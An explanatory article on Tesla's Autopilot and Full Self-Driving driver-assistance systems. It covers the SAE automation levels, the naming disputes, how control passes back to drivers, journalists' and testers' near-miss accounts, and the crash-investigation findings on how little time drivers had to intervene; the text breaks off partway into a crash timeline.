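# Tesla Autopilot failures reported by journalists, and whether drivers can take control back in time

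## What do Autopilot and Full Self-Driving do, and what is left to the driver?

Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are driver-assistance systems in Tesla cars. Both steer, accelerate and brake. Autopilot, whose driving software Tesla first released in October 2015, keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead, chiefly on motorways. FSD follows a route to a destination through city streets, junctions and traffic lights. Neither makes the car autonomous. With either system switched on, the person behind the wheel has to watch the road and correct the software's mistakes, and is still the driver under both Tesla's instructions and the classification that engineers and regulators use.

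### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, which writes engineering standards for the car industry, drew up that classification. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts features into six levels by how the driving is split between the feature and the person.

| Level | What the feature does | What the person in the driver's seat does |
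|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | May look away, but must drive on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Rides |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides |

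The levels describe features, so one car can move between them. A Tesla is at Level 1 when only its cruise control is running and at Level 2 when automatic steering is also on. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to the terms, gives a plain rule for the lower levels: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

Autopilot and FSD are Level 2 features. SAE International's chart for the standard, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), states that people using such features are driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering, and that they must steer, brake or accelerate "as needed to maintain safety". SAE's fuller table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, requires the driver to take over the entire driving task immediately "whenever required or desired". The system must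 disengage immediately when the driver wants it to, but it is not required to determine when a takeover is needed, so the driver must judge that.

A person using a Level 3 feature does not have to monitor the road or supervise the feature, but must remain available because it may issue a request to intervene, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association. SAE International (2021) states the duty as "When the feature requests, you must drive", and *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, uses much the same wording. An earlier edition of the SAE standard (SAE International, 2016) noted that a Level 3 system can keep driving "for at least several seconds" after making the request.

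A feature with a higher automation level can be less capable. FSD attempts almost any road, but it ranks below Level 3 because Tesla requires the driver to watch the road. Some Level 3 features that other makers have sold work only in slow motorway traffic.

### What Tesla has sold, and under which names

Tesla began taking orders for Autopilot in October 2014, a year before the driving software arrived. The package combined two functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a chosen speed or a chosen gap to the vehicle in front. Autosteer uses the car's cameras to find lane markings, road edges and other vehicles, and keeps the car in its lane. In the *Autosteer* chapter of the Model S owner's manual, Tesla still labels the function a beta feature, limits it to 85 mph (135 km/h) and instructs drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times.

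The name Autopilot drew criticism early. In *The most dangerous thing about Autopilot is that it's called Autopilot* (2016), CNNMoney contrasted it with Tesla's then-current owner's manual, which said at least a dozen times that drivers must watch the road and be ready to correct the car. CNNMoney also noted that Autosteer would keep working in many situations with no hands on the wheel.

Tesla began selling Full Self-Driving (FSD) in late 2016, about four years before any customer received software that could drive on city streets. The first testers got "FSD Beta" in October 2020, and by November 2022 Tesla had made it available to everyone in North America who had bought FSD. In 2024 the company dropped "Beta" and renamed the package Full Self-Driving (Supervised). InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* interprets the change as a sign that Tesla wanted to emphasize the driver's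 role.

Full Self-Driving does considerably more than Autopilot. According to the Model Y manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, it stops at and drives through intersections, makes left and right turns, handles roundabouts, joins and leaves motorways, and responds to traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians and cyclists. It changes lanes without asking for confirmation. If the driver enters no destination, it picks the most probable path. It relies mainly on neural networks that process camera images, supplemented by map data. The driver can switch it on at any speed below 140 km/h.

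Basic Autopilot became standard on new Teslas in April 2019, while FSD was a paid extra whose price rose to $15,000 in 2022 and fell to $8,000 in 2024. On 22 January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada. CBT News reported that these cars would have only Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, and that buyers who wanted Autosteer would have to subscribe to FSD at $99 a month. Electrek (2026) reported that the change applied to new orders of the Model 3 and Model Y, while Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that it applied to the whole US range and that cars sold in China still came with basic Autopilot. Autopilot remains in use on older cars.

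Tesla stopped selling FSD outright to American customers in February 2026, as Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States* had announced. Tessier's *Tesla passe la conduite autonome à l’abonnement* (2026) reported the same move to a monthly fee in Europe.

The system's name now depends on the country. In October 2026 Germany's transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the system does not take over the full driving task. Tesla had already offered the ministry a replacement name, and Lambert (2026) found in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the German website had switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving" but kept nearly all of the old sales text. Tesla's manual for drivers in China uses another term, as in *Intelligent Assisted Driving Limitations*. American customers still subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

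### California's case over the marketing

The longest official dispute over the names took place in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers. The DMV objected to marketing that Tesla published starting in May 2021. It cited the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The agency argued that the cars could not do this then and still cannot. The DMV dates the formal accusations to November 2023 in its own releases, but Reuters' *Tesla avoids suspension by California regulator after corrective marketing changes* (2026) dates the first accusation to 2022.

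Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving since 2014 and 2016 and had let them stand for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). The company also argued that the case violated its First Amendment rights.

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla that November, proposing to suspend its manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. On 16 December the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension by addressing its use of "Autopilot". Tesla withdrew Autopilot from new cars within those 60 days, although the order concerned only the name. Electrek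 interpreted the withdrawal as a response to weak demand and profits.

California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), dated 17 February, confirmed that Tesla had complied by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences. The DMV accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" because the added word makes clear that the driver must supervise. Tesla still contests the finding. Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026) reports that by 24 February the company had asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order.

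### How control passes back to the driver

A takeover is the moment when the driver resumes steering or braking after the automation has been driving. With FSD, the driver can take over by pressing the brake pedal, pressing the right scroll button on the steering wheel, or turning the wheel against the system. On cars with a gear stalk, pushing the stalk up also works, according to Tesla's support page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. Pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster but is not among the listed ways to cancel, and using the turn signal may not stop a lane change or turn that has already begun.

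What the car does after a driver disengages depends on its age and on the method used. When Autosteer cancels on a recent Model S, the electric motors slow the car, as they do when a driver lifts a foot from the accelerator. According to an older Model S manual, a driver who cancelled Autosteer by steering left cruise control on, so the car held its speed until the driver cancelled that too. Tesla advises FSD users to practise disengaging somewhere without other traffic.

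After taking over from version 14 of FSD, drivers had to choose a reason from a short menu, which Tesla removed in version 15 in November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported that many irritated owners had been choosing "Critical" whatever the cause, so those answers are poor evidence of how often FSD came close to a serious accident.

FSD also disengages by itself if the driver opens a door, releases the seat belt or shifts out of Drive, if the car's automatic emergency braking activates, or if the system becomes unavailable, for instance when something covers a camera. When it cannot steer, a chime sounds, the touchscreen displays "Self-Driving is Aborting", and the driver must take over steering immediately. The manual does not specify how much time passes between that message and the loss of steering. The driver gets little or no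 notice, whereas SAE expects a Level 3 system to give several seconds.

The procedure is gentler when the driver stops paying attention. The car monitors attention with a cabin camera and by checking for force on the steering wheel. If the driver ignores repeated warnings, FSD switches off for the rest of the trip. If the driver still doesn't resume steering, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its warning flashers and slows to a complete stop.

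Since September 2026, FSD can also take control from the driver. Gear Live's *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026) describes an update that lets FSD activate itself when it detects an imminent collision that emergency braking may not prevent, or when it classifies the driver as heavily distracted or a disengagement as accidental.

### Takeovers with and without a warning

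Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, in a motorway lane that roadworks have closed ahead. Traffic fills the next lane, so the driver can only brake, and a hard stop on a dry road takes about 65 metres. The car sounds an alert 215 metres before the barrier, telling the driver to resume control. Researchers call this alert a *takeover request*. The driver then has 150 metres, or five seconds, to start braking and still avoid a crash. This is the *time budget*. If the driver presses the brake two seconds after the alert, the *takeover time* is two seconds, with three seconds to spare.

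Suppose the software does not recognise the barrier and the car drives on without an alert. This is a *silent failure*, an error that the driver has to notice unaided. The first visible sign is that the car has not begun to slow, and the driver might reasonably see this only at 125 metres. The time budget then shrinks to two seconds, or 60 metres of travel, and a takeover time of two seconds uses all of it. The task is also harder, because the two seconds start at the first sign of trouble and the driver must spend part of them realising that something is wrong.

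Tesla's cars do issue takeover requests, as the "Aborting" message shows, but the company does not promise one before an error. *About Self-Driving*, the overview chapter of Tesla's Model Y manual, states that the features "do not guarantee collision warning or avoidance". The FSD chapter tells drivers never to predict where the car will stop or continue at an intersection, and warns that in rare cases the car may not slow properly for a stop sign or traffic light. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* refers to "numerous situations in which driver intervention may be needed". Before using FSD for the first time, owners had to click through a message, quoted by InsideEVs, warning that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

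A Level 2 driver is not promised a warning because software can raise an alert only about a condition it detects, such as a blocked camera or a lane it can no longer follow. It cannot raise one about a barrier that it has mistaken for open road. The crash warnings and emergency braking fitted to most modern cars may still step in, but SAE does not count them as driving automation because they do not change the driver's role. The driver can therefore act on an alert but cannot conclude anything from the lack of one. In the roadworks example, a car that has detected the barrier and is about to brake gives no alert at 215 metres, and neither does a car that has missed it.

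## What have journalists reported from behind the wheel?

Drivers began to publish accounts of dangerous errors within a week of Autosteer's release in October 2015. Most accounts since then describe silent failures, in which the car steered, accelerated or drove on when it should not have. Some were written by journalists about their own cars, and others reached the press from owners, a stock analyst, a former head of Uber's self-driving division and a commercial testing firm.

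### The first accounts of Autopilot

After Tesla enabled Autopilot on the Model S through a wireless update, some owners immediately tested how far the car would go with nobody holding the wheel. MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla’s Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015) describes a video in which the car swerved over a double yellow line towards an oncoming vehicle. The driver wrote that he prevented a head-on collision by jerking the wheel the other way. The article doesn't give a speed or distance.

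This driver also admitted that he had ignored warnings to take over before the car swerved. Tesla's spokesperson Khobi Brooklyn replied that drivers had to stay in control of the car and responsible for it, as pilots must with an aircraft's autopilot. But Alain Kornhauser, a transport researcher at Princeton University who drove a Mercedes with similar functions, said drivers do not necessarily know when the car has gone from following the lane well to detecting it unreliably.

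Scientific American's *How Good Is Tesla's "Enhanced Autopilot" Feature?* gives a more favourable account, written by a columnist with a new Model 3. Autopilot once braked for suddenly slowing motorway traffic before the columnist noticed it. It also did not detect a parked utility truck that stuck out into the lane, and did not follow a curve where the outer line was missing. Tesla's manual warned of both situations. The columnist still concluded that Autopilot made the driving safer, because it took over the second-by-second work and left the driver free to watch the surroundings.

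### Fred Lambert's drives, 2022 to 2026

Fred Lambert, editor-in-chief of the electric-car site Electrek, has written about several failures he experienced while driving. In 2018 he bought a Model 3 and paid Tesla C$5,000 for a package that later software updates were supposed to turn into a self-driving system. He uses FSD regularly and calls it impressive, but he believes Tesla has not delivered what it sold him.

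Lambert's first serious scare came in early 2022 in the Blue Ridge mountains, soon after he received FSD Beta. The car was taking a sharp right-hand bend when the software stopped turning halfway round and straightened the steering wheel. Lambert grabbed the wheel and braked, and believes the car would otherwise have gone over a cliff. He wrote in Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta saved me once and tried to kill me* (2024) that he had a fraction of a second to react, and that he was "hyper-vigilant" because he had hardly used the system before.

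Electrek's *Tesla FSD Beta tried to kill me last night* describes a failure on a motorway, during a night drive on Highway 20 towards Montreal. Lambert was using version 11.4.7 of FSD Beta, which he had received that week. The OECD's *Tesla FSD Beta Malfunction Nearly Causes Crashes During Journalist's Test Drive*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates his report to 1 September 2023. Lambert had set the speed to 118 km/h (73 mph). The car moved into the left lane on its own to pass another vehicle, then veered hard towards the median strip while passing. Lambert had his hands on the wheel and his eyes on the road, as Tesla instructs. He felt the car turn and steered back, which disengaged the system, but he almost lost control. A slightly larger correction could have sent him into the car he was passing.

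A few moments later he tried again. He was much more alert when the car next moved left, and this time he saw that it was heading at full speed into one of the median openings where emergency vehicles make U-turns. He again steered back in time. Because both swerves came within about two minutes, he suspected a new bug in that version. Early versions of Autopilot had sometimes taken exits by mistake, but he had not experienced that for years.

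Lambert again had "a fraction of a second", which is plausible given the geometry. A car in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has a little under a metre to spare on each side. If it turns only three degrees off course at 118 km/h, it reaches the lane line in about half a second. The driver who overlooked the barrier in the earlier roadworks example had two seconds, because the car was still in its lane and only had to stop. At the same speed, steering errors leave less time than braking errors. Lambert's second rescue was easier than his first in one respect, since he knew what the car might do, which an owner on an ordinary trip would not.

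In the 2024 article, Lambert also describes a case in which the system helped him. He was in the middle lane of a busy motorway when a near-collision and a blaring horn on his right drew his attention. As he turned his head back, a car from the right lane cut in front of him, and he believes that FSD Beta reacted before he could. He concluded that driving with FSD Beta was safer than driving without it, provided that the driver paid at least as much attention as in ordinary driving. He was not meeting that condition when the software helped him, so the benefit he describes came partly from the system compensating for his distraction.

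Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 swerved and try to drive me into a ditch*, published in August 2026, reports another of Lambert's own near-misses. He was travelling at night on Autoroute 55 in Quebec with FSD version 14.3.6, the newest release. The road was dry and empty, with fresh lane markings and well-lit signs. As the car passed under the sign for exit 217 at 110 km/h (68 mph), it signalled right and began to pull towards the shoulder. It had already passed the point where the exit ramp split off, so the manoeuvre would have ended in the ditch.

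The dashcam recorded the speed falling from 110 to 109, 107 and 104 km/h, when Lambert grabbed the wheel. The "Self-Driving" label disappeared from the display at 102 km/h. He gives no time in seconds, but if the car slowed at one metre per second squared, about as much as when a driver eases off for an exit, it took roughly 1.7 seconds to lose those first 6 km/h and covered about 50 metres. The turn signal gave Lambert an early clue that something was wrong, which he had not had in 2023. He wrote that he was ready to take control, although thousands of kilometres of similar driving without touching anything had made him confident in the system.

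### An analyst's test drive

William Stein, an analyst at Truist Securities, tried Full Self-Driving (FSD) in July 2024 after Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that they could not understand the company without using it. Stein drove a Model Y in suburban New York, according to Fox Business' *Analyst had to intervene to keep Tesla's Full Self-Driving mode from crashing*, and used FSD V12.3.6, according to Teslarati's *Truist analyst takes Tesla FSD V12.3.6 for a spin*.

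At one intersection, the Model Y accelerated while the car ahead had only partly completed a right turn. Claims Journal's *Tesla Analyst Nearly Crashes While Using ‘Full Self-Driving’* (2024) reported that Stein told clients his quick intervention prevented an "otherwise certain accident". He didn't publish the speed or the gap between the cars, so others can't check how certain the accident was.

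Stein had to take over on other occasions too, including when a police officer signalled to him to slow down for a funeral procession. On a winding stretch of motorway, the car changed lanes where the markings forbade it. *Tesla ‘Nearly Crashes’ in Full Self-Driving Mode* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that he no longer had to tug on the steering wheel to keep FSD running and could look away from the road while it drove. Stein praised how the car dealt with lane closures, potholes and the flow of traffic, but he judged the system "not even close" to full autonomy. Isidore's CNN report, *Elon Musk said Tesla robotaxi skeptics should try ‘full self driving.’*, noted that other users had described similar problems.

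### Railway crossings

In September 2025 NBC News reported that FSD was failing at railway crossings. NBC interviewed six drivers, four of whom supplied video, and found seven more videos online from June 2023 onwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025). Futurism reported that the people behind another seven online videos declined interviews. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' May Fail To Stop At Railroad Crossings* gives NBC's total as 40 incidents since June 2023, but most of these come from social-media posts.

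Italo Frigoli's account has the best support because, unlike most others, it includes a repeat of the failure in front of journalists. One evening in June, his 2025 Model Y approached a railroad crossing near his home in North Texas while the lights flashed and the arms came down. "It felt like it was going to run through the arms," he told NBC. He braked hard and stopped a few feet short. When NBC's reporters later went back to the crossing with him, the software failed again, according to Israel Hayom's *Will Tesla drive into trains?* This shows that the cause was not a single odd moment of light or traffic.

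Some failures involve the car stopping in the wrong place. *Tesla self-driving function fails at some railroad crossings, drivers warn* (Baio, 2025) quotes a Reddit user whose Model 3 followed another car onto a crossing and stopped on the tracks as a train approached. The barrier had come down behind the Tesla, and his partner had to reverse into it to get clear.

Some drivers did not intervene in time. In 2024 an Ohio owner's car drove through a lowered crossing arm and skidded off the road near a moving train. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote in a letter to NHTSA that the warning lights had been flashing for several seconds before the impact (Senator Markey's office, 2025). In March 2026 a Model 3 broke through a crossing arm at 23 mph (37 km/h) in the West Covina area of California. Electrek (2026) reported that the owner pressed the brake at about the moment of impact,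 but it had not yet learned which software version the car was running.

At 23 mph, a car that brakes comfortably for the barrier would not begin to slow until about 26 metres before it. Until then, as in the roadworks example, the driver cannot tell whether the car has detected the barrier. A hard stop from that speed takes only about 8 metres, so a driver who waits for the car to slow has the remaining 18 or 19 metres, about 1.8 seconds, to notice that it hasn't and press the brake. Drivers can gain time only by braking before they know whether the car would have done so.

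In April 2026, a Texas owner named Brown said his car had gone through a crossing gate ahead of an oncoming train. He braked only after the car had reached the far side. Electrek (2026) reported that the touchscreen then displayed "Autopilot disengaged, what happened?" FSD displays this question after drivers take over, so it came too late to serve as a takeover request. NHTSA told NBC that it had raised the crossing failures with Tesla.

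### Raffi Krikorian's crash

Raffi Krikorian is an engineer, not a journalist. He is chief technology officer of Mozilla and ran Uber's self-driving division for two years, where his team trained safety drivers in when and how to intervene. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, an article in The Atlantic, Krikorian (2026) describes a drive that ended in a crash. He and his children were travelling through residential streets in the San Francisco Bay Area on a Sunday in the autumn of 2025, on a trip he had made hundreds of times.

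Krikorian's Model X was on FSD and had driven without trouble until it entered a turn. The steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. Krikorian already had his hands on the wheel and turned it to take over, but the car hit a concrete wall. The crash wrecked the car and left him with a concussion, a stiff neck and several days of headaches. The children were unhurt. He does not give the speed, the software version or how many seconds he had to take over.

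Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem* presents the crash as a failure of FSD that a trained expert could not correct. Krikorian, who was driving, is more cautious. His memory is hazy, he relied partly on what one of his sons saw from the back seat, and he does not claim to know that Tesla's technology caused the crash. His account does not establish how much the software's steering and his own correction each contributed.

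Journalists' accounts are still useful evidence about takeovers. Lambert and Stein both regained control, but Krikorian hit a wall even though his hands were already on the wheel when he began to take over. He had started using FSD on motorways, where he thought it belonged, and then let it drive on local roads because it did well there. He attributes the crash to months of using the system, which had got him used to monitoring rather than driving, and cites research that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally.

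### AMCI's thousand miles

Unlike these drivers, AMCI Testing (2024), an automotive research firm, counted errors over a known distance. Its drivers tested FSD versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3 over more than 1,000 miles of city streets, rural two-lane roads, mountain roads and motorways, and intervened more than 75 times, on average once every 13 miles. *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test* (Dnistran, 2024) reports that in the worst cases the car ran a red light at night and crossed a double yellow line towards oncoming traffic. Guy Mangiamele, AMCI Testing's director, said the most critical errors were "split-second events" that professional drivers had to concentrate to catch.

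Mangiamele was most troubled by how unpredictable the errors were. FSD could handle an intersection or stretch of road correctly many times and then fail there, so an owner who has watched the car stop at a crossing every day for a month cannot be sure it will stop the next day.

Other errors came from the design of particular software versions. AMCI Testing's *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards* (2024) reported that FSD version 12.5.1 began to leave the left lane of a motorway only 0.2 miles before its exit ramp, and that version 12.5.3 cut the distance to 0.1 miles regardless of traffic. At 65 mph, a car covers 0.1 miles in about five and a half seconds, and it may have to cross several lanes in that time.

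AMCI's rate of one intervention per 13 miles depends on its rule for intervening. Its drivers took over whenever FSD's actions put the occupants, the public or other motorists at risk, and the firm complained that the industry has no agreed definition of an intervention. Owners who upload their own driving data count differently. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions* compared AMCI's result with the owners' figures for the same software. Lambert had also published his estimates for versions 13 and 14 in Electrek.

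| FSD version | Event counted | Miles between events | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5.1 and 12.5.3 | Takeover because of a risk to people | 13 | AMCI Testing, over 1,000 miles |
| 12.5.1 | Any disengagement | 31 | Owners' data in Electrek, over 14,000 miles |
| 12.5.1 | Critical disengagement | 174 | The same owners' data |
| 13 | Critical disengagement | About 400 | Lambert's estimate in Electrek |
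| 14 | Critical disengagement | 800 to 1,200 | Lambert's forecast before the release |
| 14 | Critical intervention | "A couple thousand" | Lambert in Electrek, August 2026 |

Chance alone does not explain the gap between AMCI's 13 miles per intervention and the owners' 31. If the interventions were independent, AMCI's count of 75 could easily have been anywhere from 58 to 92, or one every 11 to 17 miles. The choice of roads and how readily the drivers stepped in probably account for the rest. Owners tend to use FSD where they expect it to work, whereas AMCI sought out four kinds of road. AMCI's figure is a fair measure of how often a cautious professional would take over, while the owners' 174 miles is closer to measuring how often a serious error occurred. Lambert's later numbers are one person's estimates.

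AMCI Testing (2026) repeated its test with version 14.3.4 over more than 1,000 miles and found the system "dramatically improved", with strong lane positioning and control. The system still made several route-planning and navigation errors that AMCI called unacceptable, and AMCI had not yet tested it in rain or fog. AMCI published no intervention rate this time, so its two tests can't be used to measure the improvement. Mangiamele, who had earlier worried about the number of errors, now worried that drivers would supervise less closely. CCJ's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (2026) reported that some navigation errors still required unexpected takeovers.

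### What the accounts can and cannot establish

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a type of failure exists. The two swerves Lambert reported and the repeated failure Frigoli reported at the crossing show that particular versions of FSD could steer toward a gap in the median or fail to respond to a lowered barrier. Unlike crash data, these accounts also describe how a failure feels to the driver, as when Lambert felt the first swerve through his hands before he understood it.

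These reports cannot show how often such failures happen, because nobody counts the drives on which nothing went wrong. Forty reported incidents at railway crossings in a little over two years would imply a much higher failure rate if FSD had crossed tracks ten thousand times than if it had crossed them ten million times. NBC could not have known the number of crossings, and Tesla does not publish it.

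Published reports are also a skewed sample, because drivers rarely film or post an uneventful trip and editors rarely print one. In February 2026 Daniel Milligan wrote on X that his Tesla had tried to drive him into a lake, and his video drew more than 1.2 million views within hours, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ tried to drive owner into a lake* (2026). His post, which Carscoops reproduced, gave the software build as 14.2.2.4. Electrek's report gives neither the car's speed nor the moment he took over. Despite its large audience, the video is evidence of only one incident. Other errors may go unreported because owners corrected them easily or did not notice them when they did no harm.

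The accounts also cover very different software, from Autopilot in 2015 to version 14 of FSD, which impressed testers who had criticised its predecessors. The cases combined do not describe any single version. But one kind of error has recurred despite years of improvement. Lambert's car turned towards an opening in the median in 2023 and towards an exit it had already passed in 2026.

The witnesses have interests too. Lambert feels let down by Tesla, and dramatic headlines bring readers to his site. AMCI sells vehicle testing. Stein, by contrast, kept his rating and price target for Tesla's shares after the drive, so his report was not part of a case for selling them.

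### Objections from Tesla's defenders

Owners who defend the system often reply that these drivers were doing their job. Commenters under the West Covina video said drivers must supervise the car, and an owner quoted by Baio said the same after his car had crossed rough tracks without slowing. Tesla does ask this of drivers, and on this view Lambert's and Stein's rescues show supervision working. But drivers who regain control can write about it afterwards, while failed takeovers are more likely to end up in crash records. Near-miss reports therefore overstate how reliably drivers rescue the car, as well as how dangerous the software is.

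Tesla has data that most witnesses lack. After a Cybertruck on FSD hit an overpass barrier, Musk disputed the driver's story, saying the logs showed the driver had disengaged the system four seconds before the crash, TechRadar reported. Such logs can correct a false memory, but they do not by themselves settle who caused a crash, because a driver may disengage to escape an error the software has begun.

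These stories may also be out of date. MotorTrend, which had criticised earlier releases for erratic driving and near-misses, named FSD version 14 the best driver-assistance system of 2026, according to Pavlov's *Why MotorTrend named Tesla FSD (Supervised) v14 the best driver-assistance system*. Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at Nvidia, wrote that he could not tell whether a person or a neural network was driving him home, Global China EV reported. Like the reports of failures, these are first-hand accounts that don't show how often the system fails. Fan described how smoothly the car drove, which is little evidence about errors that happen once in a thousand miles.

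Tesla's software has also reportedly prevented crashes. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), a driver reported in September 2026 that his car had swerved away from a vehicle pulling out of a car park, and Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, used the case to promise faster reactions in version 15. As with Lambert's rescue in traffic, it is unclear what an alert driver would have done.

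Musk has often shared videos of long drives without intervention. Lambert objected in 2024 that nearly all of them came from California, where Tesla admits the system works better, and that one frequent contributor had evidently used a device to suppress the reminders to hold the wheel. Two Tesla enthusiasts later tried to drive coast to coast on FSD and hit road debris before leaving California.

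Even an accurate report of error-free driving is weaker evidence than it seems. If a driver covers 3,000 miles without a critical error, a standard statistical rule of thumb is to divide that distance by three, which gives 95 per cent confidence that critical errors happen no more than once per 1,000 miles on average. The record would therefore be consistent with an error every 2,000 miles. At that rate, an owner who drove a typical American mileage and always used FSD would encounter several a year.

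Tesla's own tests cover far more miles. Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of the evidence the company has assembled for European approval, reports more than 793,000 miles driven by its engineering fleet in eight European countries without a collision due to FSD's performance. That distance provides some evidence about collisions when Tesla's own staff supervise. The collision count doesn't show how often those drivers had to take over, because it leaves out errors they corrected in time.

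## What goes wrong in the worst failures, and how much warning does the driver get?

Crash investigators mostly deal with drivers who, unlike Lambert and Stein, did not correct the car in time. The investigators work from the car's logs, cameras and event data recorder, so their findings often include the number of seconds between the first sign of trouble and the impact, which the drivers' accounts lack.

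These records contain two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, the software fails to respond to something ahead, such as a parked fire engine or a lorry crossing the road. In an *error of commission*, it makes a wrong move, such as swerving out of the lane. The failures at railway crossings were mostly errors of omission, and Lambert's swerves on the motorway were errors of commission. An error of omission often leaves the driver several seconds to react, but the only clue is that the car has not slowed down. A wrong move is easier to notice because the driver sees or feels it, but it may leave a second or less.

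In 2024 the Wall Street Journal analysed crash reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA and matched them with state records to recover details that Tesla had withheld. It reconstructed 222 crashes. In 44 of them a car on Autopilot had veered suddenly, and in 31 it had failed to stop or yield for an obstacle. The failures to stop or yield caused the most serious injuries and deaths.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or there was too little evidence. In 211 of the remaining 579, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. Those 211 include 13 of the 14 fatal crashes among the 579.

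In a third group of 111 crashes in the review, the driver had apparently turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer without realising it, while cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane at speed with nobody steering. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer.

### Why the software misses obstacles and misreads lanes

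Older versions of Autopilot combined cameras with a radar, which measures how fast each object is approaching. When a car is doing 65 mph (105 km/h), a parked lorry approaches it at 65 mph, and so does every bridge, overhead sign and roadside barrier. A system that braked for all of these would brake constantly. Engineers therefore designed cruise controls of that generation mainly to follow moving vehicles, and gave little weight to radar echoes from stationary objects.

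In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* describes a commuter who was drinking coffee and eating a bagel behind a large vehicle. That vehicle moved out of the lane, leaving the fire engine ahead. According to a press summary carried by Courteville Group, the Tesla accelerated, detected the fire engine about 0.49 seconds before the crash, sounded its collision warning and hit the fire engine at about 30 mph (48 km/h) without braking. Nobody was hurt. The acceleration was normal, because cruise control returns to its set speed once it has no vehicle to follow.

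Making the software readier to brake can also make it brake when it shouldn't. NHTSA investigated complaints that Teslas at higher speeds had slowed suddenly with nothing ahead of them, a fault that drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA closed the case because of a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that this was not a finding that no defect existed. Designers have to balance missed obstacles against false alarms, which drivers complain about every day.

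Crossing traffic was another weakness, because the cars' emergency braking was built mainly to prevent rear-end collisions and the side of a trailer does not look like the back of a vehicle. After the crashes described below, NTSB recommended in 2020 that NHTSA test collision-avoidance systems against crossing vehicles and roadside safety hardware. Unfamiliar shapes cause similar trouble. In one crash that the Wall Street Journal examined, a Model 3 on Autopilot hit an overturned lorry in California in 2021. A specialist interviewed by the newspaper suggested that the software had not been trained on pictures of anything like it.

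When Autopilot takes a wrong action, rather than failing to act, the error often begins with the lane lines. Where a motorway forks, the lines on either side of the dividing wedge (the gore) spread apart, and the wedge can look like a lane. A car that follows the wrong line there steers towards the end of the barrier.

### Four fatal crashes in seconds

The first widely reported death involving Autopilot occurred near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) records that a 2015 Model S struck a refrigerated semitrailer on a road where lorries could turn across the traffic. The car was doing 74 mph (119 km/h), and its driver, Joshua Brown, did not brake or steer away. NHTSA reconstructed the scene and concluded that he should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds before the crash. To stop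 in time at that speed, a driver must start braking hard when the obstacle is still about 2.4 seconds away, assuming the same braking as in the roadworks example. Brown therefore had a time budget of more than four seconds.

Almost three years later the same kind of crash killed a driver in Delray Beach, Florida, but it happened much faster. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* sets out the sequence on 1 March 2019:

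| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.3 | The driver switches on cruise control at 69 mph (111 km/h), in a 55 mph zone |
| 9.9 | He switches on Autosteer |
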